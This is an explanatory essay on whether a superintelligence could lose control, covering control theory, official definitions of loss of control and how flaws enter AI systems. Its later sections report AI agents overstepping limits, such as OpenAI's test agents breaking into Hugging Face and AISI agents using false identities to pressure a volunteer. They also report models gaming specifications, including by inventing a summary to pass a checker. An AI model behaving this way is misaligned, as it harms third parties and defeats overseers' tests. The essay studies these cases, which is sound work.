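# Could a superintelligent machine lose control of the world it was built to improve? Imperfect designers, flawed technology and civilisational collapse

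## The question and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is a machine that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking that matters for acting in the world. Nobody has built one, but several large companies are trying to. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians, engineers and philosophers have argued about whether people could control such a machine. Control here means the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

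That argument involves two questions. The first is whether the makers would lose control of the machine. The second is whether the machine, even if it has exactly the same goals as its makers, could lose control of the world they built it to improve. The answers could differ, because the makers might keep control of a machine that proves unable to do the job, or lose control of one that does it superbly.

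### The terms

A chess program on an ordinary phone will beat nearly anyone at chess, but it can't negotiate. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead over people in negotiation, research, engineering and long-range planning all at once. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might stand as far above people as people stand above frogs or fieldmice. They distinguish it from artificial general intelligence, a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and they think superintelligence could follow soon after. There is no universally agreed technical threshold between the two, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*.

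The makers are the people and organisations that design, train and deploy a machine. For a family car, they would include the engineers who designed the brakes, the factory that fitted them and the firm that sold the car, and a mistake by any of them can end up in the finished car. Training has no counterpart in car-making. The makers of a modern AI system run a learning procedure over enormous amounts of data and then examine the result, instead of writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule.

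Misalignment is a difference between the goal a machine pursues and the goal its makers intended. For example, a satnav set to find the shortest route might send a lorry down a farm track, when its makers meant the shortest route a lorry can drive. Malfunction is a machine's failure to achieve its goal, even when that goal is the intended one. A satnav that does look for drivable roads might still send the lorry to a closed bridge because its map is missing last week's closure. The two failures look similar to the driver, but fixing the first requires a different goal, while fixing the second requires a better map.

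When people in this field write that a machine "wants" or "pursues" something, they usually mean that its behaviour steers towards that outcome. They need not assume that it has feelings or hates anyone. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a review of a decade of debate about superintelligence, Eden (2016) found that nearly all the careful accounts reject the robot uprising seen in films and attribute the danger to indifference.

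### Where the worry comes from

The idea is older than the computer. In 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman working in New Zealand, wrote to a Christchurch newspaper that humans were creating their own successors. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces how he developed this idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where machines evolve by exploiting people's economic interest in improving them.

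Alan Turing had *Erewhon* in mind when he prepared a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. At some stage, he concluded, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He expected this because the machines would outstrip us, and did not claim that they would be faulty or hostile.

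Norbert Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he challenged the assumption that a machine can produce only what people put into it, so that people can always step in and change its course. As a counterexample, he pointed out that programs that learned to play checkers were already beating the people who had programmed them, after some 10 to 20 hours of play and training.

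Wiener saw speed as the deeper problem. He granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build, but they may do so only long after it has finished its task, just as a slow driver may hit a wall before he can react. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may be bankrupted by unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener warned that if people start a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable for them to interfere, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one "which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

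That warning applies when the machine's purpose is wrong and nobody can step in before the damage is done. Neither condition requires a machine cleverer than its owner. Wiener thought cleverness would make matters worse, though, and compared the owner to a Roman slaveholder with a learned Greek slave. The master wants the slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but no slave can be completely both.

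The British mathematician I. J. Good took the step from clever machines to superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

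That condition is strange because it leaves the problem of control to the machine that people need to control, and a machine that is not docile to begin with would never give the advice. Good still supported the project, and he opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He borrowed an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, but added that he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of Good's explosion are arguably already visible in the amount of AI engineering that AI coding agents now do.

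By late 2026, those warning about AI include people who run the laboratories building it. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. Less than two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he could hardly imagine humanity keeping control of it, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. These are opinions from interested parties, and Outlook India notes that superintelligence remains hypothetical and that no AI system has yet developed its own successor without human help.

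### The argument from imperfect makers

Combining Wiener's wrong purpose with Good's runaway machine gives something close to the argument people now have in mind when they call superintelligence dangerous. That argument has four premises.

1. People will build a superintelligence and let it run much of the world.
2. Because its makers are imperfect, it will have flaws that they do not find beforehand.
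3. They will be unable to correct it afterwards.
4. An uncorrected flaw at that scale ends in existential catastrophe.

The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than human extinction. It also includes irreversible collapse, in which the institutions and industry that keep most people alive are gone for good, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps quite comfortably, but can never again influence the course of their civilisation.

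The premise about building combines two predictions, that somebody will build a superintelligence and that people will give it control of power grids, companies, laboratories and perhaps armies. The argument works only if both are true, since somebody could build a superintelligence, keep it in a sealed room and ask it questions one at a time. The usual reason for expecting people to hand over control is competition. Rendall and colleagues describe a race between the United States and China in which the fear of coming second could weaken safety practices on both sides. A similar logic could hold between firms, since a firm that checks every decision of a very fast machine will move more slowly than a rival that does not.

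The premise about undiscovered flaws is familiar from software, which often needs updates to fix flaws found after release. Even careful makers have limited time and knowledge, and they can test the machine in only some of the situations it will later face. "Flaw" here covers both misalignment and malfunction.

The argument holds that a superintelligence would be harder to correct than ordinary technology. An airline that finds a crack in a plane can ground its fleet, but the makers of a superintelligence might not notice a flaw in time, which was Wiener's point about the wall. If they did notice, hospitals and food supplies might already depend on the machine, so that nobody would dare to switch it off. The machine might also resist. Whatever its goal, it would usually achieve less of it if people changed the goal or turned the machine off, so it would have a reason to prevent both.

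Taken literally, the premise about catastrophe is far too strong, because a superintelligence could have an uncorrected flaw, such as writing bad limericks, without causing a catastrophe. The argument requires only that at least one of the remaining flaws does serious, continuing damage.

Since the conclusion depends on all four premises, a sceptic has to break only one. Moderate confidence in each also adds up to less than one might expect. Write *p*₁ for the probability that people build the machine and hand over the world, *p*₂ for the probability of undiscovered flaws given that they do, *p*₃ for the probability that correction fails given both, and *p*₄ for the probability of catastrophe given all of that. The probability of catastrophe by this route is then

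*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄

Putting every term at 80% gives about 41%, while putting every term at 50% gives about 6%. These inputs are invented to show the arithmetic. The word "given" matters because a civilisation hasty enough to hand over its power grids may also be hasty about testing, so a person who estimates each premise in isolation and then multiplies can get a figure that is much too low.

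Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method on a longer chain. His six premises, all about the period up to 2070, are that:

- powerful systems that act as agents will become possible and affordable to build;
- there will be strong incentives to build them;
- aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy;
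- some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways;
- the problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered;
- this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's argument requires less of the machines, which need not be superintelligent. According to the summary in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), they need only outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, strategy or persuasion. But his argument is also narrower, because the catastrophe is caused by machines that have the wrong goals and seek power to achieve them. The four-premise argument also allows for a machine that never seeks power but is given it, and then makes a terrible mistake.

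In public debate the reasoning is usually more compressed. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down what speakers say about AI risk into chains of steps. In one pessimistic chain, used by 12 speakers, a machine with misaligned goals preserves itself, gathers resources and displaces humanity. Another, used by four speakers, leaves out misaligned goals. This argument is that a far more intelligent being can predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so people could neither control it nor bargain with it and would be at its mercy. Turing told his radio audience something similar.

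### The argument from a well-meaning machine

Suppose a superintelligent machine has exactly the goals its makers intended, and they have put it in charge of the world. It could still fail to achieve those goals, just as a pilot who agrees completely with the passengers about where to land could be stopped by bad weather.

The second argument is that such a machine could still lose control of the world, for two reasons. First, it cannot foresee or counter everything. However capable it is, it works from incomplete information in a world of epidemics, earthquakes, rival machines and billions of people with their own plans. Second, it must create successors, which are machines that it designs, trains or turns itself into. Hardware wears out and problems change, so a machine that is to look after a civilisation for centuries can hardly stay as it is. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to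 design all the later ones, but declined to guess what principles they would use. Such a machine would face the same problem its makers did, which is how to build something more capable than itself that turns out as intended.

E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, which Taylor and Dorin summarise, describes a version of this. People live underground while a global Machine supplies their bodily needs and a "mending apparatus" repairs whatever breaks. Then the mending apparatus itself falls into disrepair, and everything ends. This doesn't require the Machine to turn against anyone, because the people have grown too feeble to live without it.

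In the terms above this is a malfunction, though an unusual one, because it doesn't require any maker to have made an avoidable mistake. Unlike the argument from imperfect makers, which starts from errors that somebody put into the machine, the argument from a well-meaning machine starts from limits that any machine would have. It would therefore still apply if misalignment were completely solved. It also doesn't depend on the makers losing control of the machine. They could have a working off switch throughout, but it would be of little use to them once nobody knew how to keep food moving without the machine.

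## What control is and how it is lost

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. By this definition, a city that keeps clean water flowing to every home has control of its water supply, although nobody there can control the rain. The definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, and goals that people can reach only by luck, such as winning a fair lottery.

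Chin and colleagues start their account of control from what people want to do, whereas many definitions of lost control start from an AI system that people can no longer restrain. They point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Control in this sense always belongs to someone, concerns some goal and comes in degrees. If a city aims for normal water pressure 95% of the time and manages 80%, it has lost some control of its water supply, but far from all.

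### Four conditions for control

Chin and colleagues argue that control requires four things: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough different responses, and subsystems with compatible goals. A city council that wants safe water in every home needs all four.

The council has to set goals and change them when circumstances change. Its broad goal leads to narrower ones, such as enlarging a reservoir by spring, and it must be able to choose another project if the ground proves too soft. It would lose this ability completely if a pandemic stopped it from meeting, and partly if its members were deadlocked over water but could still run the schools. It might also keep pursuing an old goal for too long. If it kept drawing water from a river that had become polluted, the city could meet every target for litres pumped while making people ill.

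The loop begins with sensors that measure pressure and purity. Operators decide what to do about the readings, pumps and valves carry out the decision, and the sensors then measure the result. Each step can fail:

- A blocked gauge may show normal pressure while a pipe empties, and a monthly purity test may detect contamination only after people have drunk it.
- Operators with accurate readings may freeze when dozens of alarms sound at once, or stick to a plan they made before the storm. They also need a sound model of the network, since someone who misunderstands how the pipes connect could close a valve and cut off a hospital.
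- A pump may break, or the right chemical may arrive a day late.

The third condition is requisite variety, which means that the city needs enough ways to respond. Without them, even a faultless loop will fail. A repair crew that can fix any one burst pipe will be overwhelmed if a hard frost bursts 300 in a night. Chin and colleagues count only the responses that a system will actually use, so backup pumps don't add variety if the finance department never lets anyone run them.

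Finally, the parts of the system must not work against the whole. A contractor paid for each repair may prefer patches that fail within a year. Two departments can also undermine each other, for example if one lowers the water pressure to reduce leaks while the fire service relies on high pressure at the hydrants. Alignment requires only that the contractor's work supports the council's goal where the two overlap, even if he doesn't care about public health.

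One accident can often fit several of these descriptions. Chin and colleagues discuss the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed on a cold morning. The seal could not work properly at that temperature, which is a lack of variety. But NASA was also under pressure to launch often, which conflicted with launching safely. An engineer who saw only the first problem would redesign the seal and leave the pressure to launch often in place.

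### Ashby's law in numbers

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in 1956. In its simplest form it is a counting argument. Suppose that demand for water has 12 levels, and that each step up lowers the pressure in the pipes by one more unit. The operators have three pump settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 units of pressure. Their best plan looks like this:

| Demand level | Pressure the pumps add | Pressure loss that remains |
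|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

The pressure still takes four different values, and no other plan can produce fewer. Twelve levels of demand share three settings, so at least one setting must cover four or more levels, and each of those levels produces a different pressure. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of different outcomes is at least *D*/*R*. The operators would need 12 settings to hold the pressure at a single value.

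This limit applies only if all 12 disturbances occur, the controller chooses one response to each (a combination of two pumps counts as an additional response), and the same response never turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. A water tower would break the last condition because it could absorb small changes in demand, so that several levels of demand led to the same pressure. Even when the limit applies, the city can achieve its goal with four outcomes if every home gets enough water at all four pressures.

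A cleverer operator might find the best plan sooner, but could not beat the limit with the same three settings. The only ways round it are to add responses, reduce the disturbances or accept a looser goal. A superintelligence might be very good at inventing responses, but it would still need the right one ready when something unforeseen happened.

Ashby's law also shows why alignment can make a subsystem less able to do its job. The easiest way to stop a subsystem from doing harm is to forbid some of its actions. If the council bans the highest pump setting because it once burst a main, two settings remain, and at least six different pressures will occur. Chin and colleagues call this a trade-off between variety and alignment. The makers of a superintelligence would face the same trade-off, since tight restrictions may leave the machine unable to do its job and loosening them gives it more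 ways to work against its makers.

### The official definitions

Official documents use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean people losing control of AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), described the second condition as "no clear path to regaining control". More than 100 experts wrote the 2026 report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to Inside Privacy.

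The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control more broadly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its definition covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and that wording doesn't require the loss to last. Bengio also chaired one of the Code's working groups, so the difference isn't explained by a split between rival camps.

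Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, show that whether an incident counts as loss of control depends on how the term is defined. They describe a coding agent that deleted an entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. On a literal reading of the Code, people have already lost control of an AI system, because the agent's users could not reliably direct it. But the case falls outside the 2025 Safety Report's definition because they easily regained control.

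To sort such cases, Stix and colleagues propose three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

They put the line between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion of economic damage, which they adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. They don't think the term "loss of control" should apply below that line. One of their reasons is that the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the EU market, and a deleted database would hardly have that impact.

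Their other reason is weaker. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, 12 of them concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. Eight of those were bounded, four were strict and none fell below the threshold. But people who write scenarios about AI tend to write about disasters, so the lack of milder scenarios is weak evidence for where the line belongs. Stix and colleagues also used a single damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot show a mild problem that lasts forever or a terrible one that ends within an hour.

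These definitions differ most on whether lost control can be regained. The Code doesn't specify. The 2025 Safety Report covers only cases with no clear way to regain control, while the 2026 edition also includes cases in which people could regain it through extreme sacrifice. Stix and colleagues use the possibility of recovery to distinguish bounded from strict loss of control. Chin and colleagues leave recovery out of their definition and note that people often regain control once they fix the underlying fault, as a driver may do after skidding on a wet road.

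Making recovery part of the definition is awkward because nobody may know during an emergency whether recovery is possible. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that people can turn some impossible recoveries into merely costly ones by taking precautions, such as fitting energy infrastructure with physical shutdown controls that only humans can operate. Whether a machine causes an irreversible loss of control could therefore depend on how well a country has prepared, as well as on the machine.

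Measuring loss of control on a scale lets people act on a partial loss without first having to decide whether it is permanent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older view, in which a machine either is or isn't under human control, with newer accounts that allow for degrees. One of these, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, has warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work.

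### Who has lost control of what

The official definitions all concern control of the machine, which is only one of the things that somebody could lose. Three failures are easy to confuse:

- Makers lose control of a machine when they can no longer reliably direct, change or stop it.
- People lose control of what they care about when they can no longer reliably get it, whether that is clean water or a fair trial.
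- A machine loses control of what it manages when it can no longer reliably achieve its own goals there.

Each can happen without the others. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with fake evidence that people have generated with AI. The courts face more disturbances than they can answer and lose control over whether their verdicts are sound, but no machine gains that control, and every AI system involved may have done exactly what its user asked.

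Makers could lose control of a machine even while it keeps a city's water flowing, and a machine they still control could be unable to stop the pipes from freezing.

Writers on AI often imply that people who lose control of an advanced machine will also lose control of everything else they value. Chin and colleagues observe that it is not always clear how this would happen. The claim needs its own argument, such as one showing that the machine would have a reason to interfere with people's goals and the means to do it.

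### Three hard cases

Control does not always require understanding. Suppose a machine runs the waterworks by methods no engineer can follow, but does whatever the council asks and stops on command. As long as its makers can also modify it, they have not lost control under the EU Code's definition. A lorry driver can drive without knowing how the transmission works, and a shepherd can move a flock without directing each sheep. Similarly, the council can control the water pressure, which anyone can check by turning on a tap.

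The council does not control a slow contamination that only the machine could detect, because the council's own control loop has no sensor for it. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory likewise had an obedient machine but no warning of the unsalable stock. The council may also become less able to set goals if it has to ask the machine which ones are attainable.

A machine might escape and do no harm. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. An escaped machine might likewise only take up disk space. If nobody could ever recapture it, its escape would meet the wording of the 2026 definition, but it would fit none of the three degrees in Stix and colleagues' scheme. It would do too little harm to count as bounded or strict,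 and a deviation has to be easier to contain.

On Chin and colleagues' definition, people would have lost control of the machine but not of anything important to them. That might be less reassuring than it sounds if the machine were powerful. People who live well only because an unstoppable machine happens to leave them alone have no control over their own safety.

In the last case, a machine's failure leaves no one in charge. For example, an earthquake might destroy a machine that has exactly the council's goals and has run the water supply for 30 years. If the engineers who once operated the valves by hand have retired and nobody has replaced them, both the machine and the council have lost control of the water, and nobody else has gained it.

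The official definitions fit this case poorly, because a machine that isn't operating can't be operating outside anyone's control and doesn't need to be shut down. The 2026 Safety Report recognises a "passive" loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too heavily, but it mainly discusses the "active" kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. Gruetzemacher comes closer with a category of accidental loss of control, which includes people becoming so dependent on AI that they lose the skills to survive without it. Stix and colleagues also allow for a disaster that begins with a pure malfunction, and warn that malfunctions might occur even if somebody solved misalignment. The argument from a well-meaning machine predicts this kind of failure.

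### Whether humanity ever had control

Some critics object that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021) for this argument. They also discuss Watson and Brezovec (2025), who argued that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it. A government that raises a tax, for example, cannot dictate how millions of people will respond.

Chin and colleagues accept that nobody has absolute control, but they argue that partial control is still control. No city can guarantee its water supply against every drought, and no control loop is perfect. Watson and Brezovec recommend observing how a system behaves and shaping its conditions instead of issuing commands. Someone who reliably gets results that way is in control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

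People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. In Chin and colleagues' account of the Titanic, the ship could have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg ruptured five. The captain lost control of the ship and then died. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but they still reached America. Calling the whole event a loss of control, without naming the person and the goal, would hide these differences.

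The objection is strongest when humanity as a whole is said to have lost control. Humanity has no council and sets few goals that it then pursues together, though it has sometimes done so, as in the international campaign that had eradicated smallpox by 1980. But most control belongs to cities, governments, firms and households, and concerns more ordinary goals, such as keeping the taps running. The objection does not rule out their losing that control.

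## Whether imperfect makers must build flawed machines

The second premise of the argument from imperfect makers is that a superintelligence will have flaws that nobody finds beforehand. The usual support is that people make mistakes, so whatever they build will contain some. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a rule: "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X." Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, repeat the rule and distinguish errors from failures. An error is a condition that may remain in a system for years, while a failure is an event. For example, a bridge may have a cracked girder from the day it opens but fail only when a heavy enough lorry crosses it.

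So the presence of errors is not enough to support the premise. It also matters how they get in, and whether the machine ever encounters a situation where an error its makers missed causes a failure.

### How a flaw gets in

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, trace misalignment to the difficulty of specifying goals, to training that produces unexpected behaviour, and to systems that learn the wrong goals. Suppose a city trains a machine to repair leaking water mains. Its goal could go wrong in any of these ways:

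- The city states the goal wrongly. It asks for the fewest reported leaks, and the machine disconnects the telephone line on which people report them.
- The training signal rewards something else. The city wants fewer leaks but gives the machine a point for every dry street, so the machine learns to drain puddles into the sewer.
- The machine learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. Every leak in the training district was in an iron pipe, so the machine learns to dig up iron pipes. In a district with plastic mains, it ignores the leaks and digs up sound iron.

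Better wording would fix the first machine. It would do nothing for the other two, because the city already knew what it wanted.

### Faulty instructions and faulty rewards

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, studied how AI models respond to faulty specifications. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its makers and users did not intend. In one, the model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. The model had three attempts and saw the expected answers after each. It could also decline to submit anything if it noticed a mistake. Any program it submitted that passed every test met the specification but was wrong.

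In another setting, the model had to summarise several articles, but one of the files was empty. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the code that would check its answer, which tested only for the right format, and then made up a summary of the missing article.

Every leading model in the study exploited its specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. Explicitly telling the models not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced the rate but did not eliminate it. Offering them a way to give up did not eliminate it either. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results show how these 2025 models respond to a bad specification, but not how often real specifications are bad.

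Even a clear requirement may not prevent flawed work. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent (an AI model that works through a task on its own) that had to extend a Python library. The agent considered a solution that met the requirement, then chose another that it described in its reasoning as "arguably not 'preserving', but likely acceptable". That solution failed two of the 69 tests, so the task counted as failed.

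The second route is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, a scorer gives each one points, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer misses a cheat, the cheat earns points too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for this effect in four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that relied on reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited its specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A 32% increase would raise a rate of 10% to 13.2%.

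Averaged over the pairs, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Much of this training uses coding problems, so if the training were responsible, one would expect a larger rise in the coding settings. But some of the earlier models weren't good enough at the harder tasks to reach the point where they could cheat, so part of the increase may come from greater ability.

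All six models tested at both low and high reasoning effort exploited their specifications more at high effort, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. A machine can work out what its makers meant without pursuing it, and these results are weak evidence against the hope that greater intelligence alone will lead it to disregard a bad reward.

### Goals that fit only in training

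*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts the standard example of the third route, an experiment with a video game called CoinRun. The agents were trained to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and they learned to go right. As long as the coin stayed there, nobody watching could have told whether the agents' goal was to reach the coin or to go right.

The agents remained competent, which makes this kind of flaw worse than an ordinary breakdown. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports a similar result from a game in which a mouse collects keys to open chests. In the test levels the mouse could reach at most three chests, so any keys beyond the third were useless. Some agents skilfully went on collecting them anyway.

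In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ran a more systematic test. They put agents in small mazes and rewarded them for reaching an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on a single object each, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then tested all 108 in mazes containing two objects. The tests covered all 276 pairings of 24 objects, some with colours or shapes the agents had never encountered, and each agent had 100 attempts at each pairing.

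The training did not specify what an agent should do when it had to choose between, say, a red ring and a blue cross. Yet the agents chose so consistently that Brown and Young could give each object a single score for each agent and use the scores to predict which of two objects it would reach more often. Their predictions were right for about 90% of the pairs they had left out when calculating the scores. The agents tended to follow shape more than colour, although the training did not require this. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, and when the two objects had a feature in common, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences.

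These are tiny networks in toy mazes, and nobody knows how well the findings carry over to large models. But Brown and Young could predict much of an agent's behaviour in new mazes from its training history alone, using a model with only a few parameters. This suggests that makers may be able to predict some flaws they did not intend.

Some of a model's tendencies come from the text it is trained on before anyone trains it towards a goal. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and gave them thousands of short scenarios, each with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding documents about misbehaving AI, about 1% of the total, raised this to 51%. Adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI instead lowered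 it to 9%.

Since each question had only two options, a model choosing at random would score 50%. The first two figures might therefore reflect confusion as much as bad inclinations, and the difference between them disappeared on a second set of questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. The improvement, however, held on the second set, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%, and much of it survived the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Imperfect makers can build a flaw into a machine without noticing and remove most of it once they know its source.

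### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI gave access to two outside investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

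OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and meant each to work in isolation. About 1,200 found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

The agents appear to have been trying to pass their exercises. Each exercise required the agent to use one particular weakness in a piece of software, which ExploitGym's designers estimate is impossible in 30% to 40% of cases. Agents given impossible exercises looked for another way to pass. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives more weight to attempts to look up solutions online.

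The effort was pointless. The agents believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, and most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed.

OpenAI's explanation includes all three routes. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed came from those 198. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent that keeps going after it runs out of legitimate options starts searching for loopholes. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Finally, it attributes the unauthorised communication to training in which agents were allowed to cooperate, a habit they carried over to tasks where they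 were not. These explanations of the training are OpenAI's alone, because METR's inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose.

METR's account has limits. The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. Those agents made mistakes. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them.

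Scott and Yampolskiy call a failure accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, and negligent if somebody could have. By that test, much of the Hugging Face incident was negligent. An OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team's repairs happened to wipe the agents' messages. OpenAI then resumed the tests. It had software that monitors a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

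Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called the incident "absolutely wild" on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She described it as a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

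AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to approach strangers. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to reconsider as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation.

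None of the systems was superintelligent, and both organisations had deliberately removed protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI restored ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure during the exercise fell more than a hundredfold. AISI also couldn't tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

The incidents support the modest claim that well-funded, technically expert makers can be wrong about what their machine will do in a situation they set up themselves. They don't settle whether a serious flaw would survive until release. In one sense the tests worked, because they exposed the behaviour and OpenAI locked the research model away. But the tests themselves caused the damage, and a superintelligence would presumably be more dangerous to test.

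### Are accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in any system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however careful its makers are. A system is complex, in his sense, when its parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. It is tightly coupled when one event leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days.

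Perrow's main example was the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open. An indicator light meant to help the operators showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and they assumed that it had closed. They misjudged how much water was in the reactor, cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Each fault was small and familiar, but nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow also warned against the obvious remedy of adding more safety devices, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

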